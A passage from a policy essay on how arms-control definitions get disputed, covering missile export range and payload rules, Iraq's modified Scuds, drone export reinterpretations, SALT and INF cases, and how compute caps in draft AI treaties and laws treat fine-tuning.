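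Range is the greatest distance a system can travel in stable flight with full tanks, measured along the ground. For a rocket, the calculation uses the trajectory that gives the longest range. For a drone or cruise missile, it uses a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. Limits imposed by radio links or operating rules do not count, so a drone that its operators can control only within 250 kilometres may still have a range of thousands of kilometres.

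Unlike SALT II, the Annex specifies which altitude to assume when calculating a cruise missile's range. It bases a ballistic missile's range on the missile's design, whereas the INF Treaty based it on how far the owner had tested the missile.

The Annex also requires governments reviewing an export to take account of "the ability to trade off" range and payload, since a missile with a lighter payload can fly farther. It gives no formula for this trade-off and does not specify how much rebuilding governments should take into account. A government could reasonably treat removing part of a warhead, which takes little work, differently from fitting larger fuel tanks, which requires a workshop.

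### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much payload can change the range. Suppose a single-stage rocket has 1,100 kilograms of structure and 3,800 kilograms of propellant, and its exhaust leaves the engine at 2,250 metres per second. Gravity and air resistance during the climb take 800 metres per second from its final speed. The rocket equation gives its speed when the propellant runs out:

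v = exhaust speed × ln(mass at take-off ÷ mass when empty of propellant) − losses

With a payload of 1,000 kilograms, the rocket weighs 5,900 kilograms at take-off and 2,100 kilograms once its propellant is gone. Its final speed is 2,250 × ln(5,900 ÷ 2,100) − 800, or about 1,524 metres per second. Without air resistance, a projectile launched at speed v over flat ground can travel at most v² ÷ g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For this rocket, that is about 237 kilometres.

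| Payload | Final speed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 1,524 m/s | 237 km |
| 750 kg | 1,712 m/s | 299 km |
| 500 kg | 1,937 m/s | 382 km |
| 250 kg | 2,213 m/s | 499 km |

Halving the payload from 1,000 to 500 kilograms raises the rocket's final speed by about 27 percent. Range grows with the square of speed, so it increases by about 61 percent. The rocket can therefore carry 500 kilograms for 382 kilometres, which puts it in Category I. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as carrying one tonne for 237 kilometres, which sounds well short of the regime's threshold, but the buyer would only have to fit a lighter warhead to get the longer range.

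The calculation treats the Earth as flat, assumes the best launch angle, and ignores the height and distance the rocket has already gained when its engine stops. It also ignores air resistance on the way down and fixes the losses at 800 metres per second, although a lighter rocket would accelerate faster and lose a different amount. Real missiles may also become unstable or overheat with a payload they were not designed for. The change in range between payloads is more informative than any single distance in the table.

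A manufacturer can also set an advertised range by limiting fuel or choosing an unfavourable altitude. Jeffrey Lewis's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) discusses one suspicious figure, the 290-kilometre range that Russia and India gave for BrahMos, a cruise missile they had developed together and hoped to export. A Russian general, Anatoly Mazurkevich, told an Indian news agency that Russia was reluctant to sell it to other countries, partly because a buyer could easily extend the range.

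### Iraq's modified Scuds

Iraq made this kind of change to a missile it had already bought. It acquired 819 Scud-B missiles from the Soviet Union, starting in 1974. A Scud-B could fly about 300 kilometres, not far enough to reach Tehran during Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons, estimates the missile's payload at that range at about 770 kilograms, while the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States puts it at 1,000. Either figure would put the missile in Category I.

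Iranian specialists examined fairly intact pieces of Iraq's modified Scud, the Al Hussein, that had landed in Iran in 1988. Iraqi engineers had cut the propellant tanks in half and inserted extra sections, 85 centimetres long in the oxidiser tank and 45 in the fuel tank, to hold another 1,040 kilograms of propellant. They had also reduced the explosive from 800 kilograms to 190. According to the scholar W. Seth Carus, whose account the Wisconsin Project summarises, these changes raised the range from 280 to 600 kilometres. The Iranians thought the new sections came from other Scuds, with three old missiles making two new ones.

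The simplified model gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. Adding 1,040 kilograms of propellant to the example rocket, with no allowance for heavier tanks, raises its range with a one-tonne payload from 237 to 364 kilometres. Cutting the payload to 500 kilograms without adding propellant raises it to 382 kilometres. Neither change alone would have come close to doubling the range, but together they raise it to 555 kilometres.

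Analysts never agreed on the Al Hussein's payload. GulfLINK, a US military website about the Gulf War, put the warhead at around 500 kilograms, while FAS's *Al Hussein / al-Husayn* put the payload at 300 to 350. If missiles were classified only by their usual load, the first estimate would place the Al Hussein in Category I and the second in Category II. Under the trade-off rule, this disagreement does not affect the classification, because the original Scud could already carry more than 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and the Al Hussein, with about a quarter more propellant, could almost certainly do the same.

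The regime could not have prevented the original sale, which began 13 years before the regime existed and came from a country outside it. But West Germany, a founding member, was the source of most of what Iraq needed to extend the missiles' range. The German company Thyssen contracted to supply 305 turbopumps designed for Scud engines and had shipped at least 35 when customs officers intervened. Controls on complete missiles alone would not have covered these parts.

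After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations banned Iraq from having missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, whatever their payload. Iraq developed the Al Samoud, which the CIA thought could fly about 180 kilometres. The Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, reported that an analyst named Schmucker had estimated that an improved version could carry 300 kilograms for 230 kilometres, or 200 kilograms for 300. Such a missile would have broken the UN limit with either load. Its payload would have been too small for the MTCR's Category I, but with the lighter load it would have had the 300-kilometre range needed for Category II.

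### The Black Shaheen sale

In the 1990s the United Arab Emirates wanted a long-range missile for its combat aircraft. The British company GEC-Marconi offered a design with a range just below the 300-kilometre export-control threshold, but the British government blocked it. The government allowed the offer after the company shortened the range, FlightGlobal reported. Douglas Barrie wrote in *Flight International* that the defence ministry had thought the first design's range could be increased too easily.

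The French company Matra offered a version of its Apache cruise missile called the Black Shaheen. Barrie's sources in several member countries were also uneasy about it, because its modular design might allow it to exceed the limits. The Emirates ordered 600 in 1997, according to Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles*. By then the Black Shaheen was an export version of a missile France and Britain were developing together, known in Britain as Storm Shadow. Storm Shadow had a range of about 500 kilometres.

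France and Britain maintained that the sale complied with the Guidelines. Times Aerospace gives the export version a range of 290 kilometres and a "certified" payload below 500 kilograms. Either limit would have kept the missile out of Category I if governments had accepted it as real. The US Air Force's intelligence centre listed a range of more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres).

Much of the gap between the two range figures probably came from altitude. Dennis Gormley, a cruise missile specialist cited by Lewis, said that France and Britain had calculated the range at sea level, although the missile flew a higher, more efficient route. Both figures could therefore describe the same missile with the same fuel tank. The payload figure was also a weak defence, because a certificate records what the maker has approved, while the regime's rules apply to what the missile can carry. A missile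 that flies 400 kilometres with slightly less than 500 kilograms could probably carry the full 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

The United States objected but had no veto, and the sale went ahead. In 2002 the partners adopted new definitions of range and payload at Washington's urging. These included a requirement to calculate range using the most fuel-efficient flight profile, which ruled out basing it on flight at sea level. The State Department said afterwards that the definitions would help members settle technical questions.

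By 2006 the range of the Storm Shadow missile could no longer be disputed on the old grounds, but a government could still decide that a particular buyer justified an exception. In October of that year, British officials told American officials that they would probably supply the missile to Saudi Arabia. A photographer saw a Saudi aircraft carrying one in Britain the following April, and Lewis believed that Britain and Saudi Arabia reached a deal in late 2009, though neither had confirmed it when he wrote. The lack of protest struck him, and he noted that Lockheed Martin could not sell its own equivalent because of rules that its competitors ignored.

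### Space launch vehicles

Category I includes rockets that launch satellites, even when a government has no military use for them. The Guidelines say the regime is not meant to impede national space programmes, provided those programmes "could not contribute" to delivering weapons of mass destruction. A satellite launcher can hardly meet that condition, because its technology is, according to the MTCR's own explanation, "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile.

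Because rockets can trade range for payload, the overlap is larger than one would expect from a satellite's weight. In the simplified model, a rocket needs a speed of about 1.7 kilometres per second to send its payload 300 kilometres, but an object in low orbit travels at nearly 8. A launcher that can put a 100-kilogram satellite into orbit can therefore normally carry far more than 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, if its structure can take the weight.

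The first stage of Iraq's Al Abid launcher was a cluster of five Scud-type rockets, and the second was a single one. These rockets were already Category I items. The Annex treats a whole system as Category I if it contains a Category I item, unless nobody can separate, remove or copy that item. In its only test, on 5 December 1989, the Al Abid rose and fell back. Its upper stages appear to have been dummies, but the Iraqis had shown that they could make several rocket motors work together, which would have been useful for a long-range missile.

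### Why the rule caught large drones

The Annex names reconnaissance and target drones as examples of Category I systems, alongside cruise missiles. When the partners set the threshold, few drones could carry half a tonne. Later ones, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, could carry that much over long distances. They fly slowly and use little fuel, so their ranges are very long under a rule that measures a one-way flight at the most economical speed.

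The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) excludes manned aircraft, so it does not cover exports of fighters such as the F-16, even though an F-16 can carry a nuclear bomb and a heavier load than many drones. As a result, two aircraft that could do similar jobs fell under different export policies because only one had a pilot on board.

The United States had exported Category I drones to France, Italy, Germany and Britain, all partners in the regime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Press and expert reports said China and the United Arab Emirates had also exported them, though the Emirates denied making or selling any. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air power think tank, argued that the restrictions were driving American partners to buy from China, which used the sales to gain influence and intelligence.

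### The American reinterpretations of 2020 and 2025

The United States first tried to change the rule with its partners' consent. It presented a paper in 2017, and in March 2018 it proposed treating drones below a certain maximum speed as Category II. The proposal excluded cruise missiles. It also included a definition of cruise missiles and a method for measuring a drone's speed, neither of which was in the Annex. The partners discussed the idea at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, and the United States revised it several times, but could not get a consensus.

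On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone, announcing that the United States would use its "national discretion" to treat selected Category I drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as Category II (Ortagus 2020, *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*). Arms manufacturers had lobbied for years for faster approval of drone sales (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). The Biden administration kept the policy.

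Ford defended the change as an application of the existing Guidelines. He argued that they set out a presumption, which by definition a good enough reason can overcome, like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. The United States would still examine each sale, refuse any drone that a buyer seemed likely to use for weapons of mass destruction, and deny exports of factories.

The text gives his reading some support, because it leaves the final decision to each government. But a court overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, whereas the American policy overcame the presumption of denial in advance for a whole class of aircraft. Later reviews would no longer start from a strong expectation of refusal. Washington also spent two years seeking an amendment, which suggests that it would have preferred clearer authority than the Guidelines gave it.

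The choice of speed as a criterion is also debatable. A slow drone is easier to shoot down, so it is less suited to delivering a nuclear weapon against a defended target. But its speed does not indicate how much it can carry or how far, and being slow matters less when attacking an undefended city or spreading a chemical agent. The Congressional Research Service judged the speed test's effect on proliferation to be unclear.

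In a second change, the State Department announced on 15 September 2025 that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) compared the new treatment to that of the F-16. The 2020 policy had left slow drones in Category I but gave reasons why the presumption of denial should not stop their sale. The new policy was instead modeled on the treatment of manned fighters, which the regime does not cover.

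Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s that spring, according to Stone (2025), in *Exclusive-Trump to reinterpret 1987 missile treaty to sell heavy attack drones abroad*. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reported that an American official said the change would make the United States the leading supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. The department also said that the regime remained important to American security and that its reviews would still guard against proliferation.

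### Arguments over the change

Ford mainly argued that the 1987 numbers were outdated because they now covered aircraft that posed little nuclear threat, and that refusing to sell those aircraft left the business to countries with fewer scruples. He conceded that any export control loses some sales to outsiders, but he did not think controlling slow drones justified that loss. RAND, an American research organisation, gave him some support in studies from 2014 and 2018 that played down fears that drone sales would help spread nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

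Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that if partners relaxed the rule for drones because armies mostly used them with conventional weapons, they could later do the same for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. This is the more serious objection, because the sellers of the Black Shaheen could have made the same case, since their missile carried a conventional warhead and the buyer might have found another supplier. The 2020 speed threshold at least set an explicit limit that excluded cruise missiles. Comparing drones to fighter aircraft gives other exporters a less definite limit to follow.

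Dent and Rumley of the Washington Institute welcomed the 2025 change but wanted the United States to combine it with updated non-proliferation standards and strong safeguards. The regime's members would find it difficult to agree on such standards. SIPRI (2022), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, found that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member, had made consensus even harder to reach.

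### The rules in 2026

The Annex of March 2024 still places drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres in Category I, with no exception for slow ones. American export rules for civil drones also still use these thresholds. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department made it easier to export some drones with lighter payloads to close partners without a licence, but drones that met both thresholds did not qualify (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports*, 2026).

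A further rule, which took effect on 13 August 2026, removed national security controls from many drones that can stay in the air for less than three hours and fly less than 300 kilometres. Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* reports that the Commerce Department kept its missile technology controls on any drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever its payload, and its separate controls on those that can carry 500 kilograms that far.

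## What the weapons cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the seven cases, one government owned the disputed weapon and knew its properties, while the other had to infer them. No court could settle the disputes, as Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman noted of SALT in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979).

| Case | Kind of definition | What was in dispute | Who could observe it | How it ended |
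|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | List of aircraft, plus a "similar or superior" clause | Whether a bomber with a one-way reach was "heavy" | Both could see the aircraft; only the Soviets knew its fuel load | Side declarations, 1979 and 1991 |
| SS-25 missile | 5 percent change from an older missile | The older missile's throw-weight | The Soviets fully; the Americans in part | No settlement; looser test in START I |
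| Cruise missiles in SALT II | Range above 600 km | Whether to limit them, and how to tell versions apart | Satellites could count bombers but not missiles in submarines | Counting rule for bombers; expiring protocol for the rest |
| Fractional orbital weapons | A forbidden act | The meaning of "in orbit" | Anyone with radar could see the path; nobody could see the payload | Ban by name in SALT II; the original words still unsettled |
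| Range under the INF Treaty | Distance flown, or distance possible | One missile's range and another's purpose | The Americans saw flights; only Russia knew the fuel load | No settlement; treaty ended |
| Drones, targets and launchers under the INF Treaty | General definitions with exceptions | Whether the words covered reusable drones and a naval launcher on land | Both could see the equipment; only the owner knew the software | No settlement; treaty ended |
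| Missile export controls | Payload and range together | Which flight profile to assume, and whether slow drones belonged | Mainly the maker and the exporting government | New definitions in 2002; American reinterpretations in 2020 and 2025 |

Precise numbers did not make a settlement more likely. The SS-25 rule and the INF range limits were the most exact definitions in the table, and the arguments over both outlasted the treaties. The definition of a heavy bomber was among the vaguest, yet the two governments reached an arrangement on the Backfire that they largely kept. Seven cases are too few to prove anything general, and relations between the governments were poor when the SS-25 and INF disputes reached their peak. Still, the two sides can use a number to settle an argument only if both can measure what it applies to.

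### Four kinds of disagreement

The disputes also differed in whether more information could have ended them. Suppose that each pair of governments had exchanged everything they knew.

The argument over the 9M729 was about whether the missile could fly more than 500 kilometres, a question of fact that its fuel capacity and flight records would have settled. The Reagan administration suspected the Soviet Union of nuclear tests above the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 treaty, and Pike and Rich saw that charge as a question of fact too. They pointed out in the F.A.S. Public Interest Report that the United States could best resolve it by ratifying the treaty, since its verification provisions required the parties to supply the data.

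Full disclosure would also have settled the SS-25 case. Both governments accepted the 5 percent rule, but they had no agreed baseline figure for the old missile. Timing matters more for a baseline than for other facts because, once a dispute has begun, the owner has a reason to distort the old measurement and the accuser has a reason to disbelieve it. The parties therefore need to record it at the start.

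Disagreements about words can persist even when the facts are agreed. In 1967 American officials had the same tracking data on a Soviet vehicle but disagreed about whether it would be "in orbit". The Backfire dispute included a factual argument over the bomber's range. According to the Soviet *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), Carter asked Gromyko in September 1977 for the bomber's maximum range in kilometres. When Gromyko answered that the two countries were at least 5,500 kilometres apart, Carter replied that range was not the only criterion, because an aircraft could fly its maximum distance only in one direction. Even if the two governments had agreed on the range, they would still have had to decide whether one-way flights counted before they could categorise the bomber.

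Equipment with two uses raises a further problem, because even someone who knows exactly what it does today cannot tell how its owner will use it later. The Mk-41 launcher in Romania was one example, and cruise missiles were another. Carter acknowledged the difficulty. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from 27 September 1977, he told Gromyko that the United States had tested the same cruise missile from the ground, the sea and the air, and proposed to test only from aircraft in future. Gromyko objected that a missile tested from an aircraft could quickly be mass-produced for ships or land launchers. In the Soviet account of their meeting four days earlier, he said the Americans could turn them out "like pancakes". The two men agreed on the facts about the missile but still needed a rule for what to count.

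More data can sometimes end a dispute over equipment with two possible uses, but only if the accuser is willing to judge by present use. In 1973 American satellites found about 150 new silos in Soviet missile fields. The Soviets said they were launch control centres. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), the silos reportedly had doors that could be blown clear and suspension equipment like that of missile launchers. The United States closed the matter in early 1977, after its intelligence agencies concluded that the silos were "currently used" for launch control. It had in effect chosen to classify a silo by what it held, but the foundation remained worried that the Soviets could convert the silos.

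### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

A rule can also settle a factual dispute by making the missing fact irrelevant. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

The Vladivostok agreement of 1974 set a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed systems (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The parties then had to work out how to identify them. By 1976 the Soviets were willing to count every missile of a type that had flown with MIRVs. Every SS-19 would count under that rule, but the parties still needed a way to tell which silos held SS-19s. Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that two Soviet missile fields had 180 launchers, all of the kind American analysts associated with the SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs,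 but there was "no hard evidence on the mix". The Soviets said that more than half of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs, and asked for the two fields to be treated as a special case.

An American intelligence estimate in The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, lists 120 SS-11 launchers at the two fields in October 1972. If those 120 still held SS-11s in 1976 and the other 60 held SS-19s, two-thirds of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs, which fits the Soviet statement.

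On 23 September 1977, Carter asked for all the launchers to count toward a new ceiling of 820 on MIRVed ICBMs. Gromyko agreed four days later, though he called the issue "artificially contrived" and the decision "quite painful". He insisted that American satellites could tell the launchers apart by visible features. Milburn and Watman later made a similar claim in defence of SALT II, writing that silos for MIRVed missiles looked significantly different from others. Iklé's memo shows that this was not the American view of these two fields, though it may have been true elsewhere.

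The 180 launchers took up 22 percent of the Soviet ceiling of 820 and left room for 640 MIRVed ICBMs elsewhere. If 120 of the launchers held single-warhead missiles, the Soviet Union lost 120 places under the rule, or about 15 percent of the ceiling. If only a bare majority held them, it lost 91 places.

The Soviets could recover much of that loss by putting SS-19s into the silos, since the count would stay the same. Each SS-19 could carry six warheads, so replacing 120 single-warhead missiles would have added 600 warheads at the two fields. The rule gave the United States a reliable upper limit but removed one Soviet reason to keep the less powerful missiles.

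The Americans made a concession elsewhere. Gromyko said that Moscow had agreed on the understanding that there would be no separate limit on how many heavy missiles could have MIRVs. The Soviet Union could keep 308 heavy missiles, and SALT II allowed the SS-18 ten warheads, so its heavy missiles alone could carry 3,080. Secretary of State Vance defended the exchange to senators that November (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978). He said that a limit on all MIRVed ICBMs was at least as useful for protecting American silos as one on heavy missiles, but admitted that the agreement would probably not stop the Soviets from eventually being able to threaten those silos.

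One sentence in the final text counted all ICBM launchers in the two areas toward the MIRV totals "for the purposes of this Treaty", so the Soviets did not have to admit, or the Americans prove, that the launchers held MIRVed missiles. It helped that the problem was confined to two known places. To stop it from spreading, the negotiators required visible differences between future MIRVed and non-MIRVed launchers, although the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists exempted construction programmes already under way.

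### What each remedy achieved

Type rules like this one depend on a triggering event, usually a flight test. Carter argued to Gromyko that this was a weakness, because a state could test a new missile with one warhead and later install MIRVs it had already tested on another missile. Gromyko asked, "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" In the Mershon Center paper, Milburn and Watman sided with Gromyko on the technical point, arguing that adding MIRVs changes how a missile flies so much that no military would rely on the modified missile without new tests, which other states would see. They conceded that the argument failed for cruise missiles, because a military could trust one that had never flown anywhere near its full range.

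Naming a weapon leaves the least room for argument. SALT II named fractional orbital missiles, and the INF Treaty named the SS-20. But a name covers only weapons that already exist, so those named in the INF Treaty did not include the later RS-26. Negotiators could also name a weapon to exclude it. SALT II stated that Tupolev-142 aircraft, anti-submarine relatives of a listed heavy bomber, were a different type "in their current configuration", and that this set no precedent. This settled the status of one aircraft but did not make the general definition any clearer.

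A side declaration let the Soviet Union accept a limit on the Backfire without accepting that the bomber was strategic. The declaration was useful because it limited the production rate, which the Americans could check, in place of the bomber's range, which they could not. Milburn and Watman thought camouflage could probably hide changes to the range, and they understood the production limit as compensation for that.

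The other remedies worked less well. The expiring protocol on cruise missiles restrained deployment only while the American missiles were unfinished. START I contained a better test for new missiles, but the treaty came eight years after the SS-25's first flight and did not decide whether that missile had been legal. Where the parties found no remedy, as under the INF Treaty, each government acted on its own interpretation. The American reinterpretations of the export rules had a similar result, even though the regime survived.

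### Why the treaties were ambiguous

Analysts at the time disagreed about whose fault the ambiguities were, and scholars of international law later took up the general question.

Poor drafting caused some of the trouble, as with the 5 percent rule that Humphrey criticised, but better drafting was not always possible. The Heritage Foundation wrote of "deliberately ambiguous treaty language" meant to accommodate different forces and competing political interests. The Ford administration deliberately planned to defer the hardest issues to a protocol. The Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* would also have postponed the rules against circumvention, with the aim of reaching a further agreement by October 1977. Vance told senators that the choice was between a good agreement and none, and warned them against comparing the agreement with an ideal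 one.

The foundation also argued, following the strategist Colin Gray, that the gaps were deliberate, because they matched weapons that the Soviets were developing or about to test. The SS-19 fits this account. The Soviets had refused to define "heavy" while they were preparing the missile, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, against 69 for the one it replaced. Humphrey went further and described a pattern of Soviet duplicity and American credulity. By his count, three compliance questions had taken seven years, three years and two and a half years to resolve, and every significant one had ended with the United States giving way.

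Pike and Rich accepted that the Soviets exploited loopholes but thought Americans should expect it, since companies bargain in the same way. They also found "fairly credible" Moscow's claim that a large radar at Abalakova in Siberia was for tracking satellites, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. But in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

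The suspicious explanation is right about timing, but it applies to both sides. The United States kept cruise missiles out of permanent limits while it was developing them, and resisted definitions that would have covered its aircraft in Europe. In the SS-19 case, all three explanations apply. The Soviets withheld a definition to protect the missile, the Americans knew this and signed anyway, and the resulting text was badly drafted. Even if a better drafter had pointed out the gap, Moscow would still have had to agree to close it.

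Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American legal scholars, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually mean to keep their treaties, and that much apparent non-compliance comes from ambiguous language, limited capacity and the time that compliance takes. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested in reply that compliance is often high because states sign treaties that require little of them. On that view, a definition is most likely to be disputed when it limits something a state badly wants, and states badly wanted most of the weapons in the table.

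### Boundaries that held

The seven cases are also unrepresentative, because people study boundaries that failed. The 177 dismantled American launchers, the Tupolev-142 and the silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk all raised classification questions but have attracted far less attention than the SS-25.

Secrecy makes the bias worse. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that the Standing Consultative Commission was a "silent service", whose members could expect no public recognition. A document listing every compliance question either side had raised there was classified top secret. One success became public only because officials had to answer accusations of Soviet cheating. In 1976 the Soviets were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They admitted it in the Commission before the Americans could complain, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to send no more missile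 submarines on sea trials until they had finished. The State Department later reported that they had met both conditions.

These cases therefore can't show how often treaty definitions fail. A lack of disputes over a definition also doesn't prove that it was drafted well, since the parties may have had no weapons close to its boundary.

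## Fine-tuning and later training under a compute cap

The Soviet Union defended the SS-25 as a modernised version of an older missile. AI developers routinely modernise existing models by training them further. A compute cap therefore needs rules for when the result counts as a new model and whether the compute used in later training is added to the original total.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training computation. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out fine-tuning.

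Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and then does three post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Each run uses about 11 percent as much compute as the original training, and the three together use about 34 percent. The total is 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Three runs under the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. All four runs in the example are within those limits, although their total is 7 percent above 10^24 FLOP. If the developer had merged the three later runs into one, that run would have been illegal.

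The draft's articles on definitions and on training apply each limit to a "training run", and no clause in them adds runs together. However, the commentary describes the thresholds as covering "the total operations used to train an AI", which suggests that runs should be added together. In a dispute, one side could cite the articles and the other the commentary.

The definition of a training run would not settle the argument, because it does not specify when one run ends and another begins. Developers can pause training, change the data and resume. The definition also lists "curriculum training", in which the material changes in stages, as an example of a training run. An inspector could argue on that basis that the three later runs were one run.

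Each run in the example is large enough to need approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse to approve the third. The developer's government could then complain, with some justification, that the other side had blocked a run the text allowed.

Nobody has to report a run below 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could divide the same post-training into 28 runs just under that size. The series would take about six and a half months on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. The draft also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, which might cover such a deliberate series, but someone would have to discover it first.

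A clause that added runs together would need to specify which limit applies to the total. If all training counts towards 10^24, the third run exceeds the cap. But the 50 to 100 existing models already above that figure could receive no further training, even to make them safer. If only post-training counts, towards a limit of 10^23, the second run exceeds it, and older models would each keep a fixed allowance for post-training.

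### The European one-third criterion

The European Union's AI Act uses computation to help decide who has legal duties, such as documenting a model and assessing its risks, but it does not cap training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials will apply the law. How they apply it to a modified model depends on who modified it.

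If the original developer does the later training, the result counts as the same model, along with everything else the developer does to it after the large pre-training run. The Commission adds up the compute from the pre-training run and all later training when it decides whether a model may pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP. The model in the example is far below that threshold, so its developer would only have to keep the documentation up to date.

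A different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the modified version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. In the example, a third is 2.67 × 10^23 FLOP. No single run comes close to that, but the three together reach 2.7 × 10^23, about 1 percent above the threshold.

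It is unsettled whether successive modifications should be added together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds no answer in the guidelines and advises companies to track their modifications in case they do count together.

The result also depends on which version of the model counts as the original. If each run is compared with the model as it stood just before that run, the three runs add 11, 10 and 9 percent to its compute. A moving baseline lets small steps compound. Nine modifications, each adding just under a third to the running total, would take the example from 8 × 10^23 FLOP to more than 10^25. The SALT II negotiators avoided this problem by tying their 5 percent rule to missiles tested by a fixed date.

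A developer could try to stay under a compute limit by training several copies of a model separately and then averaging their parameters. The European Commission counts the computation used for every copy toward the cumulative total. The MIRI draft's definition of training doesn't clearly cover averaging, which involves no learning.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. In the example, the threshold becomes 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the first run alone exceeds. This is eight times lower than the threshold would be if the baseline were known, so the modifier has a good reason to find out. In the SS-25 dispute, by contrast, poor data on the older missile helped the side accused of a violation.

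The substitute can also be more lenient than the real figure. The Commission may classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP, and a third of 10^25 would then be more than a third of the compute actually used.

The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more computation. It expects few modifications to meet the test now, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the law.

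### California's two definitions

California's legislature set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed. The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning were meant to produce a "derivative", which the original developer's safety duties would still have covered.

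The example is too small for this law, but the problem appears if we multiply every figure by 100. The original model then takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP, each later run takes 9 × 10^24, and the total is 1.07 × 10^26. The model would still not have been covered because, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, the bill's fine-tuning rule applied only to models already over the threshold.

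The bill's wording had other faults. Fine-tuning with exactly 3 × 10^25 FLOP met both definitions. Cheap fine-tuning met neither, because the clause on fine-tuned derivatives also required a cost above $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos put the price of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million, so fine-tuning with less than roughly 10^25 FLOP would have had no clear status. The bill also defined fine-tuning as exposing a model to "additional data", which fits reinforcement learning awkwardly, because the model learns from its own attempts.

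The legislature corrected much of this a year later. *California SB 53* (2025) again sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but it counts both the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The enlarged example would exceed the threshold on its third run. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It requires developers to publish information about their models and safety practices but doesn't limit training.

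SB 53 is less clear when two companies are involved. Its duties apply to a "frontier developer", who must have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. If one company trains the enlarged model and another does the post-training, the first has used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the second 2.7 × 10^25. On the most natural reading, the finished model exceeds the threshold but neither company is a frontier developer. A regulator could argue that the second company's figure should include the training it inherited. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions, and consider whether outsiders could verify them.

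The law also leaves open how much a model must change before it needs a new public report. Developers must publish one for any "substantially modified" version, and the largest developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Under SALT II, by contrast, both sides shared one test for a new missile.

### Where 15 percent comes from

In January 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos wrote about the reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in an American executive order that Donald Trump revoked when he took office that month. They proposed counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used for the original training, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They did not want to count all fine-tuning, because it is very common and most of it is tiny. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified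 versions of Llama, a family of models with public parameters.

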